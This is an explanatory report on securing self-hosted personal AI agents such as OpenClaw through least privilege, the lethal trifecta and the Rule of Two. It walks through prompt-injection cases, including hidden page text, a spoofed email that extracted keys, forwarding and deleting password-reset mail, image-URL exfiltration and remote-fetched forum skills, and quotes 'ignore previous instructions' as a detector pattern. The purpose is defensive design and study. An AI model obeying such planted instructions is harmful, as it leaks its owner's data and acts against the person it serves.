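# Least-privilege design for personal AI agents and the lethal trifecta

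## What personal agents are and why their powers matter

A personal agent is a language model that is connected to one person's accounts, files and devices and acts for that person through tools. The model by itself only takes in and produces text. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to read mail, run a command or fetch a web page. With tools, the model's output can cause a message to be sent or a file to be deleted. Hobbyists, meaning individuals who set up their own agents without a security team, run them on laptops, old desktops and rented servers, often giving the agents access to their everyday mail and files.

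A stranger can plant instructions in something the agent reads, or the agent can make a bad plan on its own. In both cases, the harm depends largely on which tools, accounts and files the agent can access at that moment. Least-privilege design means keeping that set small.

### How a personal agent works

The most prominent example is OpenClaw, an open-source program created by Peter Steinberger and now maintained by a nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was publicly released in November 2025 and has more than 330,000 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

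OpenClaw is built around a single process, the Gateway, which runs on the owner's own machine or server. The Gateway links the agent to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Discord, so the owner can write to it from a phone. The model usually runs elsewhere. The owner supplies a key for a model provider, and the program sends text to that provider and gets text back. "Self-hosted" therefore describes the part of the system that holds the accounts and runs the commands, which is the part this report is concerned with.

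A tutorial from freeCodeCamp, a programming-education site, follows one request through OpenClaw. The owner asks over WhatsApp how much this month's phone bill is. OpenClaw bundles the question with the agent's standing instructions, some stored notes and a list of available skills, and sends the bundle to the model. The model returns either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular inputs. OpenClaw runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the bundle and sends it back to the model. Here, OpenClaw repeats this loop to open the phone company's website in a browser, log in with stored credentials and find the balance, then sends the owner the amount and due date over WhatsApp. The text of the company's web page reaches the model in the same bundle as the owner's question.

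OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and write files, use network services and, if given a chat channel, message anyone. By default, it does so without asking the owner first.

Owners extend an agent by installing skills. A skill is a folder whose main file contains instructions in ordinary language, and it sometimes includes scripts. The model gets only a short description of the skill at first, and reads the full text if it selects the skill as relevant. Most people find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, where strangers publish them. OpenClaw advises owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code, with good reason. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February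 and May 2026, a period in which the registry introduced automatic scanning.

The agent also keeps a memory in plain text files on the owner's disk. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, one file holds long-term facts and decisions, another holds the owner's preferences, and OpenClaw loads both at the start of a session. This is convenient, but Wang and colleagues warn that malicious text planted in memory can keep shaping an agent's plans after the original web page or message has disappeared. OpenClaw now records where memory files come from and does not automatically load those marked untrusted, which reduces this risk.

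Finally, the agent can act when nobody has asked it to. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which normally wakes the agent every 30 minutes to see whether anything needs attention. Owners can edit or delete the job and add others. These scheduled jobs replaced the "heartbeat", a periodic check for which owners listed tasks in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. When a chatbot misreads a web page, the person who asked sees the wrong answer, but an agent running unattended may act on the same mistake before its owner notices.

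### Prompt injection

Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. Near the bottom, in white text on a white background, the page's author has written that AI assistants should end their summaries with a rhyme about lobsters. The agent returns a good summary, followed by a rhyme about lobsters. The model has followed an instruction from the page as if it had come from the owner, which is called prompt injection. The rhyme is harmless, but someone could use the same method to instruct the agent to forward the owner's mail.

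The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something its maker has forbidden. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker, while prompt injection makes an agent act against its own user, who may have typed nothing unusual.

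The difficulty is that software joins the standing instructions, the owner's message, the fetched page and the results of earlier tool calls into one long sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models work on) before the model processes any of it. Any record of where each piece came from is just more text in the sequence. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes wrapping outside content in markers that label it external and untrusted, and deleting strings that could imitate the boundary between one speaker and another. These labels help because a model can learn to give labelled text less weight, but nothing forces it to do so, whereas an operating system can force a program to stay out of a locked file.

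The same goes for rules that the owner writes. A freeCodeCamp tutorial recommends a file of prohibitions, such as making payments without confirmation and sharing personal information, and describes these as "hard boundaries the agent will not cross". That description is too strong, because the model reads the prohibitions in the same sequence of text as the attacker's sentences, and they make it less likely to obey the attacker without ruling it out. The tutorial itself reports that Luca Beurer-Kellner, a researcher at the security company Snyk, sent OpenClaw a spoofed email asking for its configuration file, and the agent replied with the whole file, including the keys to the owner's paid services.

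An agent can be exposed to prompt injection even if its owner blocks every sender but one, because it may still read search results, attachments and pasted logs. OpenClaw treats a successful injection as a bug only if the attack also gets past an access rule, a login or an isolation barrier, and closes other injection reports. Its developers tell owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what manipulation can achieve.

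### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The advice to limit a program's powers is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

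Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. This is useful for personal agents because a restriction that stops an agent from following a planted instruction to delete a folder also stops it from deleting the folder through its own confusion, and the owner doesn't need to predict which will happen. Saltzer and Schroeder added that if fewer programs hold a privilege, fewer need checking when someone misuses it.

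A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. This favors an allowlist, a list of the only destinations, commands or senders that are permitted, because omissions are easier to notice. If an owner leaves a website off an allowlist, the agent fails to load the page, and the owner notices and adds it. If the owner instead keeps a list of forbidden websites and forgets one, everything appears to work, and the gap may stay open until somebody uses it.

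Least privilege is harder to apply to a personal agent than to a payroll program. An engineer can list what a payroll program needs because it has one job, but a personal agent has to handle whatever its owner thinks of next, and it appeals to owners because it already has the access when a request arrives. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles, including least privilege, as warnings rather than absolute rules, and an owner will probably have to treat them that way too.

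Their principle does not explain how a program can do damage while every permission check works as intended. The standard account is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

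Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the company and the user, but could not specify which it was using for a given write. The code was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission for a sensible purpose. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a token for that file, which the user did not have.

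An agent that reads its owner's mail is a deputy of this sort, because it holds the owner's authority and reads text from anyone who has the address. It is harder to secure than the compiler in one respect. The compiler received the user's input in a known place, the file name, so a programmer could at least try to tie the right authority to it. A model receives an outsider's text mixed with the owner's, and its next tool call may depend on both. Separating the two inside the model is an unreliable defence, so security has to depend more on limiting the authority the agent is given in the first place.

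### The lethal trifecta

Removing powers one at a time raises the problem of where to start, and in June 2025 Willison gave owners a short test. He called three capabilities the lethal trifecta when one agent holds them all:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data to the attacker, which security specialists call exfiltration.

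When an agent has all three, an attacker can steal private data simply by putting instructions to fetch it and send it out where the agent will read them. A mail account can supply all three by itself, since the inbox is private, anyone can write to it and the agent can forward what it finds. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. If an agent can load an image from the web, it can put stolen text into the image's address, and the attacker's server will log that address.

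Willison prefers removing one of the three capabilities to trying to detect attacks. Vendors sell "guardrail" products that they say catch about 95 percent of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can reword a message and send it again. Removing the outward channel works even against wordings that nobody has thought of yet. He also notes that after researchers demonstrated this kind of theft against more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT, the vendors usually responded by closing the route by which data left. A hobbyist who combines tools from different sources has no vendor to do this.

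Models have become harder to fool. A strong model is worth having and probably defeats most casual attacks, but it does not make it safe to leave the three capabilities together. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which the attack success rate (the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal) was 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone may have been higher. Even at 0.5 percent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. OpenClaw also notes published success rates above 80 percent against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them.

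The trifecta is a test for the risk of data theft, and an agent that passes it can still be dangerous. An agent that can't send data out could still follow a planted instruction to wipe a photo archive. It could also wipe the archive without reading any untrusted content, because it misunderstood a request to tidy up. Least privilege is a broader rule that covers both cases, so an owner needs it as well as Willison's test.

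### Moltbook and the reach of words

Some owners also connect their agents to forums where agents post to one another. The best known is Moltbook, which Fortune (2026) described as Reddit for AI agents. When Willison wrote about the site in January 2026, an owner enrolled an agent by sending it a link to a skill file on Moltbook's website. The agent read the file, signed itself up and returned a claim link, and the owner posted a tweet to prove ownership. The skill, in a copy on ClawHub, then instructed the agent to add Moltbook visits to its periodic checks, at least four hours apart, and to begin each visit by fetching fresh instructions from the site. Glama's *Moltbook*, a set of third-party notes from February 2026, lists the next steps as checking direct messages, reading the feed, considering whether to post, upvoting and commenting. OpenClaw has since changed how it schedules such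 visits, but a scheduled job can do the same work. An agent on this routine reads strangers' text several times a day, usually with its owner absent, and takes some of its instructions from a file that the site's operators can change at any time.

Suppose a forum post urges personal agents to publish their owners' email. An agent whose only tool is the forum can only write a reply, but one that also has access to its owner's mailbox could publish the email. What agents read or post on a forum therefore matters to the extent that they can act on it, which raises the question of how much restricting their powers changes.

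## Listing the agent's powers and deciding which to remove

An owner needs a list of an agent's powers before they can remove any. Most owners will remember connecting a mail account, but other powers come with the software, and add-ons bring more.

### Taking the inventory

OpenClaw's *Overview* sorts the built-in tools into categories, which an owner can use as a first draft of the list of the agent's powers. The obvious powers are running commands, changing files, searching the web, operating a browser and sending messages. An owner is more likely to overlook the tools that create scheduled jobs, install plugins, control paired devices, or start other agents and read their sessions. A session is one continuing conversation with the model, including whatever the agent has read during it.

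Plugins are packages of code that run inside the Gateway and can add tools. Owners can also add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. A program called an MCP server presents the functions of a service, such as a mail provider, as tools. Skills belong on the list too, and if a skill fetches new instructions from a website, as Moltbook's does, the owner should note that site as a source of outside text.

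For each tool, the owner answers four questions:

- Does it read private data?
- Does it bring in text or images that an outsider could have written?
- Can it send anything out?
- Can it change something, for example by deleting a file, spending money or altering a setting?

The questions about private data, text from outsiders and sending data out come from Willison's lethal trifecta. The question about changes covers harm other than data theft. The answers should cover everything a tool can do, including what the owner never uses it for. Someone who only wants newsletters summarised may still have connected a mail tool that can send and delete messages.

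For mail, the answer to all four questions is yes. In Willison's password-reset example, the change is deleting the messages, which hides the theft from the owner.

Willison's other example of a single tool with all three parts of the trifecta is an MCP server for GitHub. It can read issues, which are reports that anyone can file on a public project, read the owner's private repositories (stores of code), and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. An attacker files an issue containing instructions, and the owner asks the agent to look through the open issues. The agent then copies material from a private repository into a pull request that the attacker can read. An owner who lists all of this as "GitHub" in the inventory will probably miss the danger. If the owner lists the three powers separately, they can see that removing access to private repositories prevents the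 theft and still lets the agent work on public projects.

The hardest question to answer correctly is whether a tool can send data out. A tool that fetches web pages can, even though it seems only to read, because the addresses it requests can contain stolen text, just as an image's address can. Willison adds that even a link shown to the user can leak data if the user clicks it. It is safest to assume that any tool can send data out if it can request an address the agent has composed.

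Once the owner has decided to remove a tool, OpenClaw can enforce the decision outside the model. It applies its tool policy before each call to the model, so the model never receives a denied tool's description. This is much firmer than a written instruction not to use the tool. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* explains that a denial overrides a permission, but warns that denying `write` does not deny `apply_patch`, a separate tool that also alters files. Denying the whole file group, `group:fs`, avoids this problem.

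### A home agent with seven powers

Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw on a desktop computer, under the same user account they use themselves. The agent has their mail, their calendar, their home directory (the folder that holds a user's documents and settings) and a shell. It operates the browser profile in which they are already logged in to their usual sites. They write to it through a Telegram bot, and a scheduled job sends it to an agent forum every four hours. The inventory looks like this:

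| Power | Reads private data | Admits untrusted content | Sends data out | Changes something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Yes | Yes, from anyone with the address | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar | Yes | Yes, through invitations | Yes, by inviting guests | Yes |
| Home directory | Yes | Yes, in downloads and saved attachments | No, unless a folder is shared or synced | Yes |
| Shell | Yes | Yes, by downloading it | Yes | Yes |
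| Logged-in browser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including purchases |
| Telegram bot | Yes, the owner's chat with the agent | Yes, in forwarded messages | Yes | Yes, it can edit and delete messages |
| Agent forum | No, apart from the agent's own direct messages | Yes | Yes, mostly in public | Yes, it posts and votes |

Some rows cover more than their names suggest. The home directory, for example, includes the folder where OpenClaw keeps its own records. The pre-August 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security* tells owners to assume that anything in that folder may be secret. It lists credentials for chat channels, keys for model providers and transcripts of past sessions, which can contain pasted passwords and file contents. An owner who removes the mail tool but leaves the home directory may therefore leave last month's mail where the agent can read it. OpenClaw's more recent *Tool and agent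 permissions* advises against giving file tools the whole home directory.

The browser row covers every site where the owner is logged in, so a careful inventory lists the bank, the shops and the social media accounts separately. OpenClaw normally gives the agent its own browser profile, but this owner has connected their everyday one to avoid logging in again.

The agent here uses Telegram through a bot, so it sees only what people send to the bot. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* considers a riskier setup, in which the agent has the password to the owner's own Telegram account. That agent can read everything in the account, and it treats a link from an unknown sender like a message from family. Telegram would then carry much the same risks as mail.

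The owner can now look for dangerous combinations of tools. Mail, the calendar, the shell and the logged-in browser each complete the trifecta alone, so suppose the owner removes all four. The home directory, the Telegram bot and the forum remain. The home directory gives the agent private data, and the forum exposes it to untrusted content and lets it send data out. An attacker can ask for a tax return in a forum post, and the agent can paste it into a reply. The owner would miss this by checking tools one at a time, because neither the home directory nor the forum completes the trifecta alone.

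The shell lets the agent bypass restrictions on other tools. If the owner denies the file tools and web access but keeps the shell, the agent can still read or delete files and download web pages by running commands. This makes the shell the best candidate for removal, unless the owner can name a regular task that needs it.

If the agent can create scheduled jobs, a forum post could also cause it to create one that keeps running after the visit ends. For any agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends denying the tools for creating scheduled jobs, administering the Gateway, and starting or messaging other sessions.

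### What OpenClaw allows by default

An owner who has changed no settings needs to know what the software permits by default. Older guides are unreliable on this because OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 31 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) describes that release as the largest update in the agent's history.

The current version of OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults "conservative" and tells owners they are in good shape if they keep them. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. In group chats, the agent works only in groups on an allowlist, and usually only when someone mentions it. Most chat channels also require pairing. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* explains that an unknown person who writes to the agent gets a code that expires after an hour,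 and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. There are exceptions. The ready-made container images accept connections from other machines by default, which could surprise a cautious hobbyist, since people often choose them for isolation.

These defaults restrict who can talk to the agent. The defaults for what the agent can do are permissive:

- Shell commands run directly on the owner's machine without approval. OpenClaw calls this intentional.
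- The sandbox, an isolated environment for running tools, is off until the owner turns it on.
- If the owner has not chosen a tool profile (a preset list of permitted tools), OpenClaw filters out none of its core tools.
- An agent with the message tool can send to other conversations and other chat services, so a session in a web chat can post to a connected Discord channel.
- An agent running outside the sandbox can read and message every other session on the same Gateway.

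With its default settings and no sandbox, OpenClaw labels its permission mode "full access". The word "conservative" fairly describes the rules on who may send the agent messages, but it poorly describes the agent's powers.

Pairing protects only one of the routes by which strangers' text reaches the home agent. A stranger who messages the Telegram bot gets a code and no further response, but the agent will read the same person's email or forum post without any pairing. If the owner has set up OpenClaw's Gmail connection to wake the agent when mail arrives, a stranger's email can also start the agent working. OpenClaw handles each such email in a separate session, apart from the owner's conversations, but the agent still has all its tools in that session.

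OpenClaw can also restrict tools according to who sent the current message, so that a guest in a group chat can't run commands. This doesn't solve the problem either. When the owner asks for a summary of an email, OpenClaw grants the owner's tools, as designed, but the email's author can still influence how the agent uses them. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

Defaults also change between versions. Documentation from before 2.0 described session tools as reaching only the current session and any it had started, but they now reach the whole Gateway. The older setup process separated direct messages by sender, while the current one puts them all in one shared session unless the owner chooses otherwise. Upgrading also turns on permission to send messages across chat services, unless the owner had explicitly switched it off. An agent can therefore gain powers without its owner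 changing any settings, so it makes sense to redo the inventory after a major update.

By default, an agent in the current version of OpenClaw can ask a built-in helper to make lasting changes to the configuration, which can affect the agent's restrictions. Under full access, the helper makes permitted changes without asking the owner, although other restrictions on tools and files still apply. Under a restricted mode, a person must approve the changes. An owner tightening an agent's permissions should also deny it access to this helper.

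### The audit command and the hardened configuration

OpenClaw includes a command, `openclaw security audit`, that looks for risky settings. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends running it after any change to the configuration. It checks, among other things:

- whether strangers can message the agent, and whether open chat rooms have access to powerful tools;
- whether other machines can reach the Gateway or control its browser, and whether its passwords are weak;
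- whether other users of the computer can read OpenClaw's files;
- whether OpenClaw loads plugins without an allowlist;
- whether settings contradict one another, as when the owner has denied the file tools but left an unrestricted shell, or has configured a sandbox and never switched it on.

The checks for contradictory settings are probably the most useful to a hobbyist, because these mistakes give a false sense of safety. An owner who has carefully filled in the sandbox settings has little reason to suspect that the sandbox isn't running.

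Without options, the command reads the configuration and files without changing anything. According to OpenClaw, adding `--deep` also tests the running Gateway and includes checks supplied by plugins. Adding `--fix` replaces open group access with allowlists and tightens permissions on OpenClaw's files, but it does not remove the shell or turn on the sandbox. The audit reports unrestricted shell commands as a general warning rather than proof of a fault, because they are the default. When there are several findings, OpenClaw advises owners to deal first with any agent that has tools and accepts messages from anyone, then with exposure to the public network, and to leave choosing a stronger model until last.

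The home agent could do fairly well in this audit because only its owner can message it and its Gateway is closed to other machines. But the main checks do not cover its reading of strangers' mail and forum posts while it holds private files. A clean audit shows that the settings are sound for an agent that takes input only from its owner, so the inventory is still necessary.

For owners who want to start from a restricted state, OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* provides a short configuration to copy. It selects the "messaging" tool profile, which omits the web and browser tools, and then denies further groups:

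| What the configuration denies | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Runtime tools | Run shell commands or other code |
| File tools | Read, write or edit files |
| Automation tools | Create scheduled jobs, manage plugins, administer the Gateway or use the configuration helper |
| Session tools that start or message other sessions | Hand work to other sessions through those tools |
| Elevated mode | Run commands outside a sandbox |
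| Access to other agents | Read their sessions or send them messages |

It also separates direct messages by sender. OpenClaw suggests selectively re-enabling tools for agents the owner trusts, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

This configuration removes the home agent's access to the home directory, the shell and the browser. The agent probably loses the forum too, because it has no remaining tool for loading the site. It may keep its access to mail, because the messaging profile implicitly permits tools from any MCP server the owner has configured, and nothing in the hardened configuration denies them. If the owner connected the mail account through an MCP server, the agent can still read private mail, take in strangers' text and send messages. The strictest configuration OpenClaw provides for owners to copy can therefore leave the whole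 trifecta in place. Adding `group:plugins` to the denied tools blocks the mail tools, along with every other plugin and MCP tool. An owner who still wants mail summaries can instead deny the MCP server's sending and deleting tools by name.

### The trifecta and the Rule of Two

With the inventory complete, the owner needs a rule for which combinations to forbid. Willison's is that no agent should hold the whole trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

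- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or some other reliable check must validate them.

The property about untrustworthy inputs matches Willison's, but the other two are broader. B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so a payment account counts even if it holds no private data. C also covers changes of state, so deleting a file counts even if no data leaves the machine.

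Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary mail assistant, Email-Bot, which receives a spam message telling it to collect the inbox's contents and send them to an attacker. The designer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. Without A, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's message never reaches the model. Without B, it works in a test environment with no sensitive data. Without C, it can read everything but can send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. A hobbyist would probably remove C, since a mail assistant that can't read mail from strangers or work with real mail isn't very useful.

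The difference between the rules shows most clearly in cases where nobody steals data. In the following table, "allowed" means that the rule raises no objection to the agent's combination of powers:

| What happens | Trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A forum post gets an agent with file access to publish a tax return | Forbidden | Needs supervision |
| A downloaded document gets an agent with file tools and no network access to delete the family photos | Allowed | Needs supervision |
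| A seller's listing gets an agent that can use only one shop's site to order ten blenders on a stored card | Allowed | Needs supervision |
| An email gets an agent that can't send anything to change the account number in a saved invoice | Allowed | Needs supervision |
| A forum post gets an agent that controls only a thermostat to turn off the heating in January | Allowed | Depends on whether the thermostat counts as sensitive |
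| An agent that reads nothing from outsiders misunderstands a request to tidy up and deletes the photos | Allowed | Allowed |

The deletion, the purchase and the altered invoice are all serious, but the trifecta covers none of them. The blender case shows that an attacker can profit without learning anything about the owner. Meta also treats spending as serious, requiring its imaginary travel assistant to get a person's confirmation before making a reservation or paying a deposit.

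The thermostat shows a weakness in the Rule of Two. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule's diagram, which labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". But an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things is safe only if nothing it can change matters. The owner therefore has to treat any system as sensitive if changing it would cause real trouble. The thermostat then counts as sensitive, so the agent needs supervision.

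Neither rule covers the agent's own mistakes. Both address harm that starts with an attacker's text, so an agent that reads only its owner's messages passes both, even if it can destroy a lot. Meta says its rule does not deal with agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The owner therefore has to check separately which actions on the inventory they could not undo. For the home agent, these include sending mail, completing purchases and deleting files that have no backup. These powers are worth removing or putting behind an approval step even if no stranger can reach the agent.

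Meta's limit applies "within a session", but an agent may change its combination of powers partway through a task if the order is right. It could research a holiday on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate or change anything, and only then read the owner's calendar. Text from the web would still be in the session, but instructions hidden in it could no longer make the agent steal or alter anything. If the agent read the calendar first, its contents would already be in the session when the agent reached an attacker's page.

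OpenClaw's default sessions are poorly suited to counting powers one session at a time. Direct messages from every channel go into one continuing session, agents outside the sandbox can read other sessions, and memory files carry text from one session to the next. A home agent that visits the forum in the morning and reads mail in the afternoon may appear to have separate sessions even though text moves between them. Unless the owner has closed those routes, it is safer to count the powers of the whole agent.

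The Rule of Two is the better rule for a personal agent, because an owner has at least as much reason to fear a wiped disk as leaked data. It is also much harder to follow. Even an assistant that sorts incoming mail into folders and never sends anything has all three properties, since it reads strangers' messages, has access to private mail and changes the mailbox. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule easily, including background tasks where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. An owner who finds the full rule impractical can at least avoid the trifecta, and require supervision only for changes that are hard or impossible to reverse.

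### What a forum agent has to give up

A forum agent, meaning a personal agent that reads and posts on a forum for agents, starts with two parts of the trifecta. It reads posts that anyone's agent could have written, and it publishes replies that anyone can read. An agent that only reads is safer, but taking part in the forum requires both reading and posting. The owner can therefore remove only the third part, access to private data, without ending the agent's participation.

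An attacker doesn't need a server to collect data from an agent that posts on a forum, because the attacker can read the posts there. Palo Alto Networks describes the same kind of theft on social media, where instructions hidden in a web page could lead OpenClaw to read secrets and publish them in a post that no one has checked.

Removing private data from the home agent means removing its access to mail, the calendar, the home directory, the shell and the logged-in browser, because each can supply something worth stealing. It also means removing the memory files, which hold facts about the owner, and access to other sessions, where the agent could read what the owner said on Telegram. The owner even has to avoid mentioning anything private when chatting with the agent on Telegram. The Rule of Two leads to much the same list. Reading posts and writing replies already give the agent properties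 A and C, so the rule excludes property B, which covers private data and also sensitive systems such as a payment account, even if they contain no secrets.

The remaining agent has a forum account, a model and an empty working folder. It can still post nonsense or repeat a scam, but it can't publish its owner's tax return because it has never had access to that file. Few owners would accept this agent as their only assistant, so most have to choose between giving up forum access and moving it to a second agent that shares nothing with the first.

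## Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Moving the forum to a separate agent that shares nothing with the main agent is safe, but the main agent then can't use anything the forum agent reads. Complete separation is impractical for mail, because much of what an owner wants done starts with a message from somebody else. The usual compromise is to pass a small amount of information from one agent to the other. A reader agent takes in untrusted content and has no dangerous tools, while an acting agent has the tools and sees only what the reader agent passes on.

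### How the split works

Suppose a dentist's office emails to say that it has moved an appointment to 14 January at 10:00. Someone has broken into the office's mail account and added a line telling AI assistants to forward their owners' password-reset messages. A split system would handle the email like this:

1. A scheduled job starts the reader agent and gives it the new message.
2. The reader agent fills in a form with fixed fields: the kind of message, chosen from a short list, and a date and time.
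3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks the form and rejects any kind that isn't on the list and any date that isn't valid. It also adds the message's number in the mailbox, so that the owner can find the original.
4. The acting agent collects the form, which records an appointment change to 14 January at 10:00.
5. The acting agent updates the calendar, because the owner has told it to do so for appointment changes.

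The reader agent may try to obey the added line, but it can't send mail, and the form has nowhere to put a request about passwords. The attacker can still make the agent enter the wrong date, which would be a nuisance. A wrong account number on a payment form could send the owner's money to a thief, so the owner needs to choose fields in which a false value would do little harm.

### Splitting the home agent

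For the home agent, the obvious split puts the forum on one side and mail and the shell on the other. But mail is also full of strangers' text, and an acting agent that opens raw mail is as exposed as before. Giving the forum and the mailbox to the same reader agent would be worse, because that agent would have both private mail and a public place to post it. The owner needs three agents:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | What it must not have |
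|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agent | Forum posts | Post, vote, hand over a form | Mail, files, shell, notes about the owner |
| Mail reader | Incoming mail and calendar invitations | Hand over a form | Sending or deleting mail, web access, shell |
| Acting agent | The owner's messages and checked forms | Send mail, change the calendar, edit files, run commands | The forum, raw mail, web pages |

The owner removes the logged-in browser because it combines strangers' text with the owner's accounts. Each remaining agent lacks a different part of the trifecta. The forum agent has no private data, the mail reader cannot send anything out, and the acting agent reads no untrusted content. Together they still have all three parts, so the arrangement's safety depends on strictly limiting what they can pass to each other. Nothing should pass from the acting agent to the forum agent, because anything the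 forum agent receives could end up in a public post.

OpenClaw lets an owner define several agents on one Gateway, each with its own workspace folder, sandbox setting and lists of allowed and denied tools. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the Gateway enforces such limits on sub-agents while they run, so the limits do not depend on the model's cooperation. The owner would deny the file, shell and automation tools to the forum agent and the mail reader, and deny the web tools and the forum skill to the acting agent.

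The owner should deny the acting agent the easily forgotten tools that read other sessions. A reader agent's transcript contains the original email or post in full, so an acting agent that opens the transcript sees everything the form was meant to keep out.

OpenClaw recommends using a reader agent, with read-only tools or none, to summarise untrusted content for the main agent. This is a good start, but the summary is free text, so it can still pass an attacker's instruction to the main agent.

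### Cheng and Tsao's experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) measured how much the split helps. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which people wrote emails to make an AI mail assistant send messages its user had not requested. From the contest's 461,640 submissions, Cheng and Tsao kept 22,899 distinct texts that had succeeded in its first phase, and tried them all on a single OpenClaw agent running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Only 649 (2.83 percent) succeeded.

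Cheng and Tsao then ran those 649 against three defences: structured output on a single agent that could still send mail, a two-agent split without structured output, and both together. In the two-agent split, the reader agent's only tool stored a summary. The acting agent could fetch the summary, send mail and store a result, but it never saw the email. With structured output, the agent that read the email had to write its summary in JSON, a standard format for labelled fields, giving the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

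| Scenario | Attacks | Structured output alone | Two agents alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Answer a question from retrieved emails | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Steal budget figures from retrieved emails | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

Most of the protection came from separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts. Structured output on its own was weakest against data theft, where more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Cheng and Tsao explain that a persuasive email can get the model to write instructions into a free-text field, and a single agent can then act on them.

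Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural, which is true of the reader agent, because no wording can make it use a tool it doesn't have. It is less true of the acting agent, because injected content still reached 63.7 percent of the summaries in the full design. A checking program looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but they had set it to record what it found and let everything through. The acting agent could have sent mail in any of these cases but didn't. The defence then depended on the model ignoring the injected content, as it does with a single agent.

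Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that the attacks were also not adapted to the defence. The contestants had written them against a different assistant with older models, and nobody tried to write one that would survive being summarised and passed on.

The choice of the 649 attacks may also make the defences look more effective than they are. All of them had succeeded once against the single agent, so the attack success rate against it was 100 percent by construction. Because models vary from one run to the next, some of these attacks would probably have failed against the same agent on a second try. The difference between two successes and none is too small to mean much. If the attacks were independent, zero successes in 649 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5 percent. The results are good evidence that the split stops attacks already in circulation, but not that it would stop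 an attacker who knows the owner uses it.

### Hiding the text from the acting agent

Fixed fields work for an appointment but not for a summary of an email, which has to be free text. Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), written two years before he named the lethal trifecta, proposes a way to handle such text without showing it to the model that has the tools. The design has a privileged model with tools, a quarantined model without tools, and ordinary software, called the controller, that passes things between them.

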